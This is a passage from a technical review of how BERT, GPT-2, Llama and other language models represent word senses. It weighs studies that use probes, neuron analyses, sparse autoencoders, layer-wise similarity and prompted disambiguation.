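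The usual correction is to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation:

*t*ᵢ′ = (*t*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardised vectors agreed better with human similarity judgments, and the apparent decline in the upper layers disappeared. Another correction is to compare the rank order of the numbers in two vectors instead of the numbers themselves, which limits the effect of extreme values.

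Dominant dimensions may have contributed to XLNet's poor matching scores in its upper layers, although those scores came from the large model and these measurements came from the smaller one. They may also have lowered the clustering scores of Yenicelik and colleagues. Their effect on comparisons between occurrences of the same word is less clear, because the random pairs mostly involved different words.

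A linear classifier is less affected by the problem, because it can give a dominant dimension a small weight. Standardising also can't create or destroy linear separability, because it only shifts and stretches the axes, which turns every plane into another plane. Claims about clusters, unlike claims about linear separability, depend on the choice of distance measure.

### Probes, controls and held-out words

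A linear classifier has a different weakness, because with enough dimensions it can separate almost anything. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points with two kinds of label, whatever their labels, unless the points lie on one line. Four points can be labelled so that no line separates them. In general, a plane in *d* dimensions can produce any two-way labelling of *d* + 1 points, barring special arrangements. The vectors of the 12-layer BERT have 768 numbers, so a plane can split up to 769 occurrences of a word even if they are labelled at random. Very few words have that many labelled occurrences in SemCor, so a perfect fit to the training sentences is no evidence that senses are encoded linearly, and the classifier has to be tested on other sentences.

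Yenicelik and colleagues took this into account. They used PCA to reduce the vectors before training and tested on occurrences held back from training. For "was", "one" and "is", a linear classifier separated the two most common senses with these average accuracies, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 44% | 80% |
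| 50 | 70% | 87% |
| 100 | 85% | 89% |

With up to 500 occurrences in 20 dimensions, a plane can hardly ever separate randomly labelled points, so the 80% reflects a real pattern. That pattern may be one of grammar rather than meaning in the ordinary sense. WordNet's main senses of "be" differ largely in grammar, such as whether the verb links its subject to a quality or to something identical with it. A classifier could label many occurrences correctly by detecting whether an adjective follows. Yenicelik and colleagues chose these words because few others have enough labelled examples, and they report similar results for further words.

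A probe can succeed even on held-out sentences by recognising words. For example, it might learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without learning anything about verbs (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). This is why *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task described earlier, which gives words random labels.

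*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for such a control just memorises each word's label, because the control labels a word like "love" always as a noun or always as a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, learned random word labels with 74% accuracy. A high control score is partly due to the vectors, though the control assumes that they contain no information about the random labels, because a vector that identifies the word makes its label easy to look up.

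The standard control doesn't suit word senses because it gives every occurrence of "bank" the same label, whereas a sense probe has to give different labels to different senses. A better control would shuffle the sense labels among the occurrences of each word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the equivalent for a different task, in which a state's position in a chain of reasoning could reveal the answer. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position alone can't help. All 50 probes in its main comparison beat that control.

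Testing on new words is stricter still and can lower scores sharply. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a probe had to recognise whether one word names a more general kind of thing than another. Its accuracy exceeded 90% when one of the two words had appeared in training, but fell below 60%, close to chance, when both were new. In their own tests of relations between nouns, Cao and colleagues kept training and test lemmas apart and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. After this subtraction, the best F1 was 0.27 for recognising that one thing has another as a part, and only 0.12 for synonymy. A linear rule for recognising shared meaning thus carries over poorly to new words, at least in the final layers they used.

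A probe for broad classes such as "food" and "organization" can be tested on words it wasn't trained on, whereas a probe for the senses of a single word can't, because a new word has new senses. Zhao and colleagues divided their data by word and still reached almost 85% F1 with BERT, so the vectors encode general categories and not just a separate code for each word. However, their classifier had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so this result is not evidence for a linear encoding.

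### A subspace for senses

Coenen and colleagues trained a matrix to project each 768-number vector into fewer dimensions, bringing occurrences with the same sense closer together and moving those with different senses apart. Training raised the average cosine similarity within the same sense and lowered it between different senses. Without a limit, it mostly pushed apart groups that were already distinct, so they restricted how far either average could move. The labels came from SemCor words that had at least two senses with at least two examples each, which left 8,542 senses.

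They then repeated the matching on the standard test collection with the projected vectors, and did the same with random matrices of the same size.

| Dimensions kept | Trained projection | Random projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 4.3 |

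Without any projection, the score was 71.1. Coenen and colleagues concluded that a lower-dimensional space may contain the sense information, since 128 dimensions did as well as 768. But projecting onto 128 random directions lowered the score by only about a point and a half, so most of the 128-dimensional result doesn't depend on finding special directions. A random projection roughly preserves the angles between vectors as long as enough dimensions remain.

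The bottom rows give better evidence, because training matters more as the space shrinks. But at 16 dimensions the trained projection is barely above the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8, so a space that small has lost most of what context contributed. The test words also overlap with the training words, so it is unclear whether the projection would help with words it wasn't trained on.

Training improved the scores of earlier layers more than those of the final layer. This suggests the earlier layers contain sense information that plain cosine similarity misses. Coenen and colleagues also compared their matrix with one that another team trained to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. The two matrices seemed to use nearly perpendicular directions, and Coenen and colleagues conjecture that BERT represents meaning and syntax in separate subspaces.

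### Word form and meaning inside the layers

Occurrences of a word resemble each other partly because they are the same word. Ait Hou and Hwa designed the sentence-pair comparison described earlier to separate this effect from that of shared meaning. They measured neurons, the units in the part of each layer that follows attention. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer.

Each of their 407 words was a noun or verb with two clearly different senses and at least five sentences per sense. They excluded 31 verbs such as "be" and "have", whose listed senses reflect grammar more than meaning. The four kinds of sentence pair ranked as follows by how similar the neurons' activations were at the target word:

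| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | Highest similarity | Second highest |
| **Different word** | Third highest | Lowest |

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a word such as "bank" used in two different senses had more similar vectors than two synonyms used in the same sense. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the synonyms. The result also held on Wikipedia sentences for the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20.

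Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models don't merely inherit this pattern from their input, but their evidence is mixed. The ratio that compares form with meaning is bound to be high in the starting vectors, where every occurrence of a word is identical. In GPT-2 it starts at 0.71, rises slightly to 0.74 in the first layer, and then falls permanently below its starting value. In BERT and ELECTRA it is below the starting value from the first layer on. A simpler reading for these two models is that word form enters with the input and context gradually weakens its influence.

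#### Few selective neurons, many weak ones

To see which neurons respond to meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated for each neuron the gap between its average activations for the two senses, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

|μ_A − μ_B| / σ

A neuron counted as sense-selective if the result exceeded 2, and as sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was fairly active. In almost every layer, under 1% of neurons were sense-selective. The highest share was 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B. Some of these neurons may have passed by chance. If no neuron responded to sense and activations followed a normal distribution, about 1.3% would still pass the threshold with five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% with ten. The words in the study had between five and 15 sentences per sense, and about ten on average.

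Linear probes then predicted the sense from different groups of neurons. Accuracy was 91.1% for the selective neurons, 41.9% for the blind ones and 68.9% for a random group. Accuracy at identifying the word itself was around 85% for every group. Part of the gap between 91% and 42% probably comes from how the neurons were selected. The sense labels had already been used to sort them into groups, and nothing in the published method indicates that the test sentences were left out of that step. With so few sentences per sense, neurons picked because they separate the labels will tend to separate them again. Selection could also explain why the blind neurons scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common senses. Each test leaves out one sentence, which makes the other sense slightly more common in the remaining data, so a probe whose neurons carry no signal will tend to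 predict the wrong sense. The 68.9% for random neurons is free of this selection effect.

The results differ on CoarseWSD-20, which has far more data. GPT-2's most selective quarter of neurons reached 89.8%, all neurons together 88.3%, and the blind neurons, which individually carry almost no information about the sense, 83.6%. Evidently the blind neurons carry a great deal of information in combination. This weakens the claim that a very small group of neurons encodes the senses and fits a linear encoding spread across many units.

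The selective neurons seem to affect GPT-2's predictions. Ait Hou and Hwa disabled 142 neurons per word by replacing their activations with their averages, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Disabling the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Disabling the neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Disabling blind neurons changed perplexity by less than 0.2 for either sense. In another test, GPT-2's preference for words that fit the right sense dropped from 73% to about 65% without the selective neurons, and by less than a percentage point without the blind ones. These results are more direct evidence than a probe's accuracy that a model uses sense information,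 but the effects are small and the contrast with blind neurons shrank in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters.

#### Removing word form

Word form also appears to occupy a small subspace. Ait Hou and Hwa took 62 words and subtracted a synonym's average activations from each word's, which should leave mainly the difference in form. They then ran PCA on these differences to find directions to remove.

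| Directions removed | Excess similarity from word form, GPT-2 | Excess similarity from word form, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| 50 | −0.028 | −0.032 |

Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, cut the ratio of form to meaning by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. The raw excess in the table fell further, by 61% and 66%. After 50 directions were removed, synonyms were more similar to each other than different senses of one word were. However, the published details report that similarity rose between senses of the same word and fell between synonyms, which would widen the gap instead of closing it. The numbers are mostly consistent if the two signs are reversed.

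### What sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector from a language model as a combination of a few directions from a much larger learned set:

**x** ≈ **x**₀ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Each **d**ᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features in any one sentence. Training uses no sense labels. It rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features. If each feature corresponds to a single concept, as researchers hope, the two meanings of "space" should activate different features.

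Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. An autoencoder passes on a pair if the strongest feature for the word is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't. Three publicly available sets of autoencoders gave these results:

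| Language model | Accuracy | Same meaning, same feature | Different meaning, different feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 38% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most errors occur when the meanings differ but the strongest feature stays the same, so that feature seems to depend more on the word than on its sense. It does sometimes change with the sense. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the strongest feature in GPT-2 favours words such as "flight" and "gravity", and for the space between someone's teeth it favours "occupied" and "vacated".

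The test considers only the strongest feature, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge may reflect something other than the word's meaning. Weaker features could still distinguish the senses. Minegishi and colleagues also found that when a word was used in different senses, the full sets of feature strengths were further apart by cosine than the original vectors. They take this as evidence that autoencoders separate meanings better. But sparse vectors tend to be further apart in general, so the comparison would also need pairs in which the word has the same meaning.

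Ait Hou and Hwa looked at all the active features and found the same tendency to follow word form. In GPT-2, between 18% and 33% of the features active for an ambiguous word, depending on the layer, responded about equally to both senses. An autoencoder with four times as many features did not separate senses any better. One feature responded this way for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on nearly half of all inputs. Its automatically generated label describes it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs.

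## Do autoregressive models encode senses in the same way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and its relatives, while most large language models in use today are autoregressive. Autoregressive models' token vectors also contain sense information, but a word's vector can't reflect anything that comes after the word. In the Llama and Qwen families, senses tend to separate most clearly in the first half of the network.

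### The missing right-hand context

An autoregressive model reads "The bank was muddy" from left to right. When it computes the vector for "bank", attention can draw on "The" and on "bank" itself, but not on "muddy". At any layer, the vector at position *i* is a function of the first *i* tokens only:

**t**ᵢ = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ᵢ)

The vector for "bank" is therefore identical in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was robbed", at every layer and in a model of any size, so any read-out must assign the same sense to both. If "bank" has its financial sense in 90% of the sentences that begin with "The bank", a rule applied to this vector can be right in at most 90% of them, and only by always choosing the financial sense.

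The vector for "bank" is already fixed when an autoregressive model reaches "muddy". Attention lets the vector for "muddy" draw on the one for "bank", so the river sense can be encoded at "muddy" or at a later token. Reading the wrong sense from the vector for "bank" is therefore poor evidence that the model has misunderstood the sentence.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, asked which layers of generative models reflect word meaning. Besides the missing later context, they point to a mismatch in the training objective. A masked model predicts the word at the hidden position, while an autoregressive model has to represent the current word but predict the next one. In the upper layers, its vector for "bank" may therefore reflect the next word, such as "was", more than the meaning of "bank". This could make the sense harder to read from the vector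 even if every useful cue came before the word.

### Ways to give the vector more context

Researchers can leave the weights alone and change either the text or the place where they read the vector.

| Remedy | Text given to the model | Where to read the vector |
|---|---|---|
| A later token | The bank was muddy. | The full stop |
| Repetition | The bank was muddy. The bank was muddy. | The second "bank" |
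| A question | The bank was muddy. What is the meaning of the word "bank"? | The second "bank" or the question mark |

The full stop comes after the whole sentence, so its vector can reflect all the cues. But that vector isn't specific to any one word, so if a sentence contains two ambiguous words, it has to represent the senses of both, and nothing marks which part of the vector concerns which word.

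A prompt can direct the later token towards the word in question. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* reports that word meaning showed up best in the lower layers, except when a prompt was used and the meaning was read from the last symbol, such as a punctuation mark, which has no meaning of its own. In that case, performance rose steadily with depth. This makes sense if the upper layers mainly prepare predictions, because the prediction at the end of a prompt about meaning is itself about meaning. The result comes from using a prompt and a later token together, so it doesn't establish that the full stop of an ordinary sentence would work as well.

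If the researcher repeats the sentence, the vector can still be taken from the word itself, and the second "bank" can draw on "muddy" in the first copy. Matching against sense vectors works as before, provided the researcher repeats the labelled sentences too. However, the model may not use the cue, because it can predict each next word in the repeated sentence by copying, which requires no knowledge of the sense.

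Asking about a word's meaning affects the vector at the word as well as the one at the end of the prompt. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common nouns. They gave each model a noun with 16 others and had it choose the two most closely related, until every noun had appeared alongside every other. They correlated the similarities implied by these choices with the similarities between the model's vectors. When the vectors came from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", the correlation averaged 0.43 over all layers and models. It was 0.35 when they averaged each noun's vectors over 50 natural sentences, perhaps because this mixes senses and topics.

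The best layer was also different, about 30% of the way through the network with the question and with two task instructions, and about 72% with the natural sentences. The question contained no example sentence, so the experiment tested the general meanings of words, not their senses. Still, it suggests that the best layer depends on the surrounding text as well as on the model, so layer weights derived from ordinary sentences may work poorly for a prompt.

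### Where homonyms separate

Liu and colleagues found the early peak in Llama 2 mentioned above, around layers 6 to 8 of 32. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, they used cosine similarity corrected for anisotropy on the Word-in-Context task, which is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They concluded that the lower layers of generative models encode word meaning and the higher ones make predictions, whereas the higher layers of masked models represent word meaning better.

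A broader comparison supports the first half of that conclusion for newer Llama models. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on English and Chinese homonyms. The English words came from a published list of homonyms with two unrelated meanings, and the Chinese words came from a dictionary. Ten sentences were generated for each meaning, using GPT-4o for English and ChatGLM4 for Chinese. The two meanings were the same part of speech for half of the homonyms and different parts of speech for the other half, as with "fly" the insect and "fly" the action.

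Ma and colleagues measured angles instead of cosines, because equal steps in cosine don't correspond to equal steps in angle. If θ is the angle between two vectors in degrees, their angular similarity is

*A* = 90 − θ

For each homonym, they averaged *A* over pairs of sentences with the same meaning and over pairs with different meanings. From each average they subtracted a baseline *B*, the angular similarity of random words from the same sentences. The disambiguation score is the difference:

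*D* = (*A*same − *B*same) − (*A*cross − *B*cross)

If the baselines are equal, a score of 17 means that uses with different meanings are on average 17 degrees further apart than uses with the same meaning. These are the best scores for some of the models, with the layer in brackets:

| Model | Reads context on both sides | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Yes | 25.3 (12 of 24) | 6.8 (15) |
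| BERT-large | Yes | 20.8 (15 of 24) | Not tested |
| Multilingual DeBERTa-v3-base | Yes | 18.0 (6 of 12) | 10.6 (11) |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 13.0 (21 of 24) | 1.0 (15) |
| GPT-2 Small | No | 9.6 (9 of 12) | 1.9 (6) |
| GPT-2 XL | No | 15.8 (48 of 48) | 2.5 (29) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 16.9 (6 of 28) | 6.7 (23) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 16.9 (6 of 32) | 6.7 (24) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 15.1 (8 of 28) | 6.4 (9) |
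| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 14.0 (8 of 28) | 6.9 (10) |

For English, Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 6 of 32, close to the range in Llama 2, although the data and measure differed. But not all autoregressive models peak early, since GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL did best at their final layer. In Chinese, the Llama models peaked much later than in English. Models that read the context on both sides of a word don't all peak late either. BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large did best near the middle.

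#### Does reading both sides help?

Ma and colleagues conclude that models with context on both sides represent homonyms better than much larger autoregressive ones. DeBERTa-v3-large scored well above Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly 20 times as many parameters. But RoBERTa-large scored below both Llama models in the table, and two multilingual versions of RoBERTa scored below 10. Right-hand context can't fully explain the differences, because scores for models that use it range from 7.8 to 25.3.

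A larger angle also doesn't necessarily make a sense easier to identify. On Ma and colleagues' measure, the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 separated homonyms by 18.5, 11.4 and 24.4 degrees. In the SemCor test by Teglia and colleagues, the best layers of the three models were within two points of each other at choosing the right sense, and RoBERTa was only 1.4 points behind DeBERTa-v3. The two tests used different words, but the comparison suggests that a small angle can be enough to distinguish senses if the vectors within each sense lie close together. The difference between 25 degrees for DeBERTa and 17 for Llama may therefore correspond to little or no difference in accuracy.

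The position of the cue also complicates the comparison. An autoregressive model shows little or no separation between senses when the cue follows the homonym, but the main scores average these sentences with those in which the cue comes first. A fairer test would score the two kinds of sentence separately.

#### Size, language and part of speech

Larger models weren't consistently better. The two Llama models in the table were almost tied in English, and the smallest Qwen model had the highest English score in its family, though the differences among the Qwen models weren't significant. All the models did worse in Chinese than in English. Most were trained mainly on English, and a BERT-type Chinese model and multilingual DeBERTa had the best Chinese results. Ma and colleagues also suggest that single Chinese characters are often ambiguous, which could make the words built from them harder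 to separate.

Nearly all models separated homonyms more widely if the two meanings had different parts of speech. (The paper's conclusion states the reverse, apparently by mistake, since its results section is clear about the direction.) For English, this effect almost always peaked in an earlier layer than overall separation did, so grammar seems to contribute early and other information later. Grammatical cues are useful to a left-to-right model because they often come before the word. For example, "a" before "fly" suggests the insect and "to" suggests the action, even if all the other clues to the meaning come afterwards.

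Ma and colleagues contrast this with studies of people, in which homonyms that cross parts of speech produced more brain activity, a sign of greater effort. But brain activity and the angle between vectors measure different things, so more activity isn't the opposite of a wider angle. A person could need more effort to process such words and still tell their meanings apart more reliably.

### Distances that shrink while predictions diverge

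K. Jack Scott, Narun Pat and Veronica Liesaputra traced ambiguous words through three autoregressive models in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, the source of the swap experiment described earlier. The models were GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The words were homonyms, such as "bank", and words that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse" and "cloud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted most of the sentences containing these words, and the researchers edited them.

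At every layer, they compared the vectors for a word in two sentences by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. They also asked what the model would predict if it ended at that layer. This technique, called the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to obtain a probability for every possible next token. To compare the probabilities *P* and *Q* from the two sentences, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

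*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

which is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. These are the results for homonyms:

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Distance (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small | Divergence (mean) | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distance (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
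| Llama-3.2-3B | Divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distance (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

For Llama and Qwen, the researchers ranked the divergences on a scale from 0 to 1 because some values in the late layers were infinite. In all three models, the two uses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. The predictions differed most at the end. In Qwen, the distance between the two uses rose again in the last layer, to 0.50. Words with newer meanings behaved like homonyms.

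The swap experiment gave similar results in all three models. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the top ten predictions matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. The overlap was 66% to 79% for homonyms in the middle layers, and 23% to 34% in the early ones. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers keep the distinction between meanings but encode it in a way that cosine distance measures poorly.

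If so, reading senses from late layers by cosine similarity would underestimate how much sense information the model encodes. This is plausible and agrees with the advice not to use the final layer by default, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the figures make it seem.

#### What the distances measure

Scott and colleagues compared each word's two meanings but had no pairs in which a word keeps the same meaning in unrelated sentences, so we cannot tell how much of a distance of 0.63 comes from the change of meaning and how much from the change of sentence. Their control on Llama compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, well below those for homonyms. But the control sentences contain the same words in a different order, whereas the homonym sentences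 differ in subject, vocabulary and often grammar. The control therefore rules out word order as the explanation, but not most of the other differences. The control distances also rise and then fall across the layers, as the homonym distances do, although the meaning of "cat" never changes.

Many of the sentences also put the cue after the ambiguous word, where it can't affect that word's vector. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" can reflect only "The bank". In "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", it can reflect "I need to go to the bank" but not "to deposit money". The distance between the two vectors therefore can't come from the mention of a river or money. One pair that the paper uses to illustrate the swap design, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has identical text up to and including "bank", so the two vectors must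 be identical and swapping them would change nothing.

The cosine distances are also not corrected for anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to crowd together in similar directions. Scott and colleagues argue that anisotropy can't explain the peak, because earlier work found that the vectors of autoregressive models crowd together most in the middle layers, which should make distances there smaller. However, Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's vectors crowd together most in the last layer, so all distances might shrink there, whatever the words mean. Ma and colleagues corrected for crowding and found no late decline in GPT-2 Large or GPT-2 XL, but they did find one in the Llama and Qwen models, where the pattern has better support.

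#### How the pairs were chosen

The study included a word pair only if the model's next-token predictions differed enough between the two sentences. The divergence had to exceed 0.5 for the layer measurements and 1.0 for the swaps, and swap pairs also had to share less than 40% of their top predictions. Because the study selected pairs for divergence, it can show at which depth the predictions diverge, but not how often an ambiguous word leads a model to different predictions.

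The rule also favoured differences in grammar. Most of the homonym pairs that qualified for swaps in all three models combine different parts of speech, such as "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". The next word after the noun "arm" might be "and" or "in", while after the verb it is likely to be "the". A model can make that distinction from the part of speech alone. "The loud bark scares small children" and "The rough bark protects the tree" did not qualify in any model, and neither did a pair about a car trunk and a tree trunk. The rule tended to exclude pairs of nouns with unrelated meanings, which would have been the clearest test of sense.

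The swap results have a similar limitation. After a swap in the last layers, almost no attention steps remain through which the change could reach later tokens, so the researchers could get a 95% overlap only by reading the predictions at the ambiguous word itself. The swap therefore transfers the model's prediction of the next word, which the last layer's vector necessarily determines.

#### The rise in divergence

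The steep rise in divergence may be partly an artefact. Scott and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁰ to the probabilities to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the divergence to about 23. GPT-2's late-layer average of 16.45 is close enough to this limit to imply that the two sentences lead to almost entirely different predictions. Yet the two sentences seem to have shared about a third of their top ten predictions in the swap experiment, which used stricter criteria. This estimate is based on the overlap after early swaps that had little effect.

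One possible reason is that the published formula multiplies each vector directly by the output matrix, whereas these models first rescale the vector. Vectors tend to grow longer with depth, and without rescaling, longer vectors give more extreme predictions. Cosine distance ignores length, so the two measures could move in opposite directions even if the information about meaning stayed the same.

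The researchers also set one layer's activations to zero at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this in the early layers removed almost all of the distance and the divergence in later layers. In Llama, it never reduced the distance by more than about 14%, but it reduced the divergence by 95% or more. Scott and colleagues found no architectural explanation, since Llama and Qwen have similar designs and GPT-2 differs from both. Setting a whole layer to zero destroys far more than information about meaning, so the experiment can't show where a model resolves an ambiguity.

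The study measured distance, not how accurately senses can be named. If all distances in a layer shrink by the same factor, the nearest sense vector stays the same and matching scores don't change. Scott and colleagues acknowledge leaving open whether a linear probe could recover the meaning at each layer. Ait Hou and Hwa's probes of GPT-2's neurons suggest that it often could, but they don't show whether token vectors from late layers of Llama or Qwen are worse for reading senses than those from middle layers.

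### What models answer and what their vectors show

An autoregressive model can also answer a direct question about a word's meaning. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi and others gave models a sentence, a word from it and the word's WordNet definitions, and asked for the correct definition. GPT-4o scored 82.3 F1 on a corrected version of the standard collection with no examples, and 83.2 with three. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored below the most-frequent-sense baseline. On new sentences from news sources, collected to rule out memorised test items, GPT-4o scored 84.3. It scored 45.6 on items chosen because every trained disambiguation system in an earlier study had got them wrong, a selection that guarantees low scores for those systems.

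When the models could explain a word freely instead of choosing a definition, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations. This suggests that part of the shortfall on WordNet, but not all of it, comes from having to match a meaning to an editor's wording. For example, in a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street", GPT-4o chose the definition of "start" as a sudden movement of surprise.

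Prompted answers vary with the wording of the request and the order of the definitions, weaknesses that vectors don't share. On one of the competition datasets, GPT-4o's score ranged from 66.8 to 72.1 depending on the wording, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 31.2 to 52.5. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, average performance fell, most of all for Llama-3.2-1B, which tended to choose early options. That preference works like the first-sense rule described earlier, so part of a small model's score with unshuffled definitions may come from WordNet's ordering.

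Answers can also draw on what a model has already learned about a word. Navigli describes a test by Yae and others that replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one but kept the original meanings as options. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70% on the ordinary multiple-choice task to about 56%, and smaller models fell below 40%, barely above guessing. An invented word also removes legitimate evidence, such as the fact that a particular sense of a word often appears with a particular preposition, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models ignore context.

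These scores aren't directly comparable with those for read-outs. GPT-4o's 82.3 is higher than LMMS's 75.4, but GPT-4o is far larger, the test labels are different, and the prompt includes definitions along with the full sentence. Outside researchers also can't examine GPT-4o's token vectors. Comparing an open model's answers with its own vectors is more informative.

According to Scott and colleagues, Capone and others asked instruction-tuned models in 2024 to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings agreed moderately well with human judgments but correlated only weakly with the similarities between the models' own vectors. Scott and colleagues propose that this mismatch comes from the pattern they found in late layers, where vectors move closer together while predictions move apart. However, they used models without instruction tuning and did not ask them for similarity ratings.

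A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the vector at the ambiguous word reflects only the text before it, whereas a model has processed both sentences in full by the time it gives a rating. If the cue to the word's sense comes after the word, the rating can be right while the vector remains ambiguous. Dominant dimensions could also distort the cosine similarities without affecting the ratings. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the comparison with cues placed before the word, vectors from several layers and standardised dimensions.

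The form of the question also affects how well a model's answers match its vectors. When Schiekiera and colleagues had eight models choose related nouns from a fixed list, the word similarities computed from those choices had a correlation of 0.43 with the similarities between the models' vectors, averaged over all layers and extraction methods. When the models freely named five associated words, the correlation was 0.18, probably because open answers rarely overlap enough for a reliable comparison. A model's vectors matched those of the other models much better, at 0.74, so much of the structure is common to all eight. A weak correlation between a model's answers and its vectors can therefore result from how researchers collect the answers, even if both reflect the same knowledge of meaning.

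## Can senses be recovered with no sense-labelled examples?

Almost every read-out described so far relies on sentences that people have labelled with senses. For nouns, text from Wikipedia can replace those sentences with little loss, as long as a dictionary still supplies the list of senses. Doing without the dictionary is much harder. On ordinary text, programs that group a word's occurrences without any labels have not yet scored higher overall than a baseline that gives every word one sense.

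### Definitions and encyclopedia text

The simplest method, matching new occurrences against definition vectors alone, does poorly. LMMS's definition vectors scored 58.7, and *SENSEMBERT* (Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli, 2020) reports 63.9 for nouns, which is lower than the 67.6 from always choosing a noun's most frequent sense.

One likely reason is that the token vector for "mouse" comes from one position in a sentence, whereas a definition vector averages every word of "a hand-operated electronic device", including "a".

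One dictionary example per sense is not enough to recover senses reliably. *MirrorWiC* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) stored one WordNet example sentence for each sense, or a sentence of the form "mouse means ..." where WordNet had no example. Matching against these sentences with frozen BERT scored 52.9% on the standard collection, well below the most-frequent-sense baseline of 64.8%. The dictionary examples are also effectively sense-labelled, since each is listed under a particular sense.

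SensEmBERT, built by Scarlini and colleagues, collects running text for each noun sense. It uses BabelNet, a network that merges WordNet with Wikipedia and other resources, and NASARI, which ranks the words most typical of each concept's Wikipedia pages. For the animal sense of "mouse", these words include "rat", "rodent" and "cat". The procedure has six steps.

1. Take a concept and find the concepts that BabelNet links to it as more general, more specific or otherwise related.
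2. Compare their Wikipedia pages with the page for the original concept, and keep the ten most similar concepts of each kind. If BabelNet links a concept to two meanings of the same word, keep it only for the closer meaning.
3. Collect the sentences from the remaining pages.
4. Run them through BERT, and average the token vectors of each typical word *w* to get **v**_w.
5. Average these word vectors, giving more weight to words that NASARI ranks higher.
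6. Join the result end to end with the definition vector.

The comparison in step 2 uses the ranks of the words that both pages' lists contain. If *r*₁(*w*) and *r*₂(*w*) are the ranks of *w* in the two lists, and the lists share *n* words, the similarity is

Σ_w 1/(*r*₁(*w*) + *r*₂(*w*)) ÷ Σᵢ 1/(2*i*), for *i* from 1 to *n*

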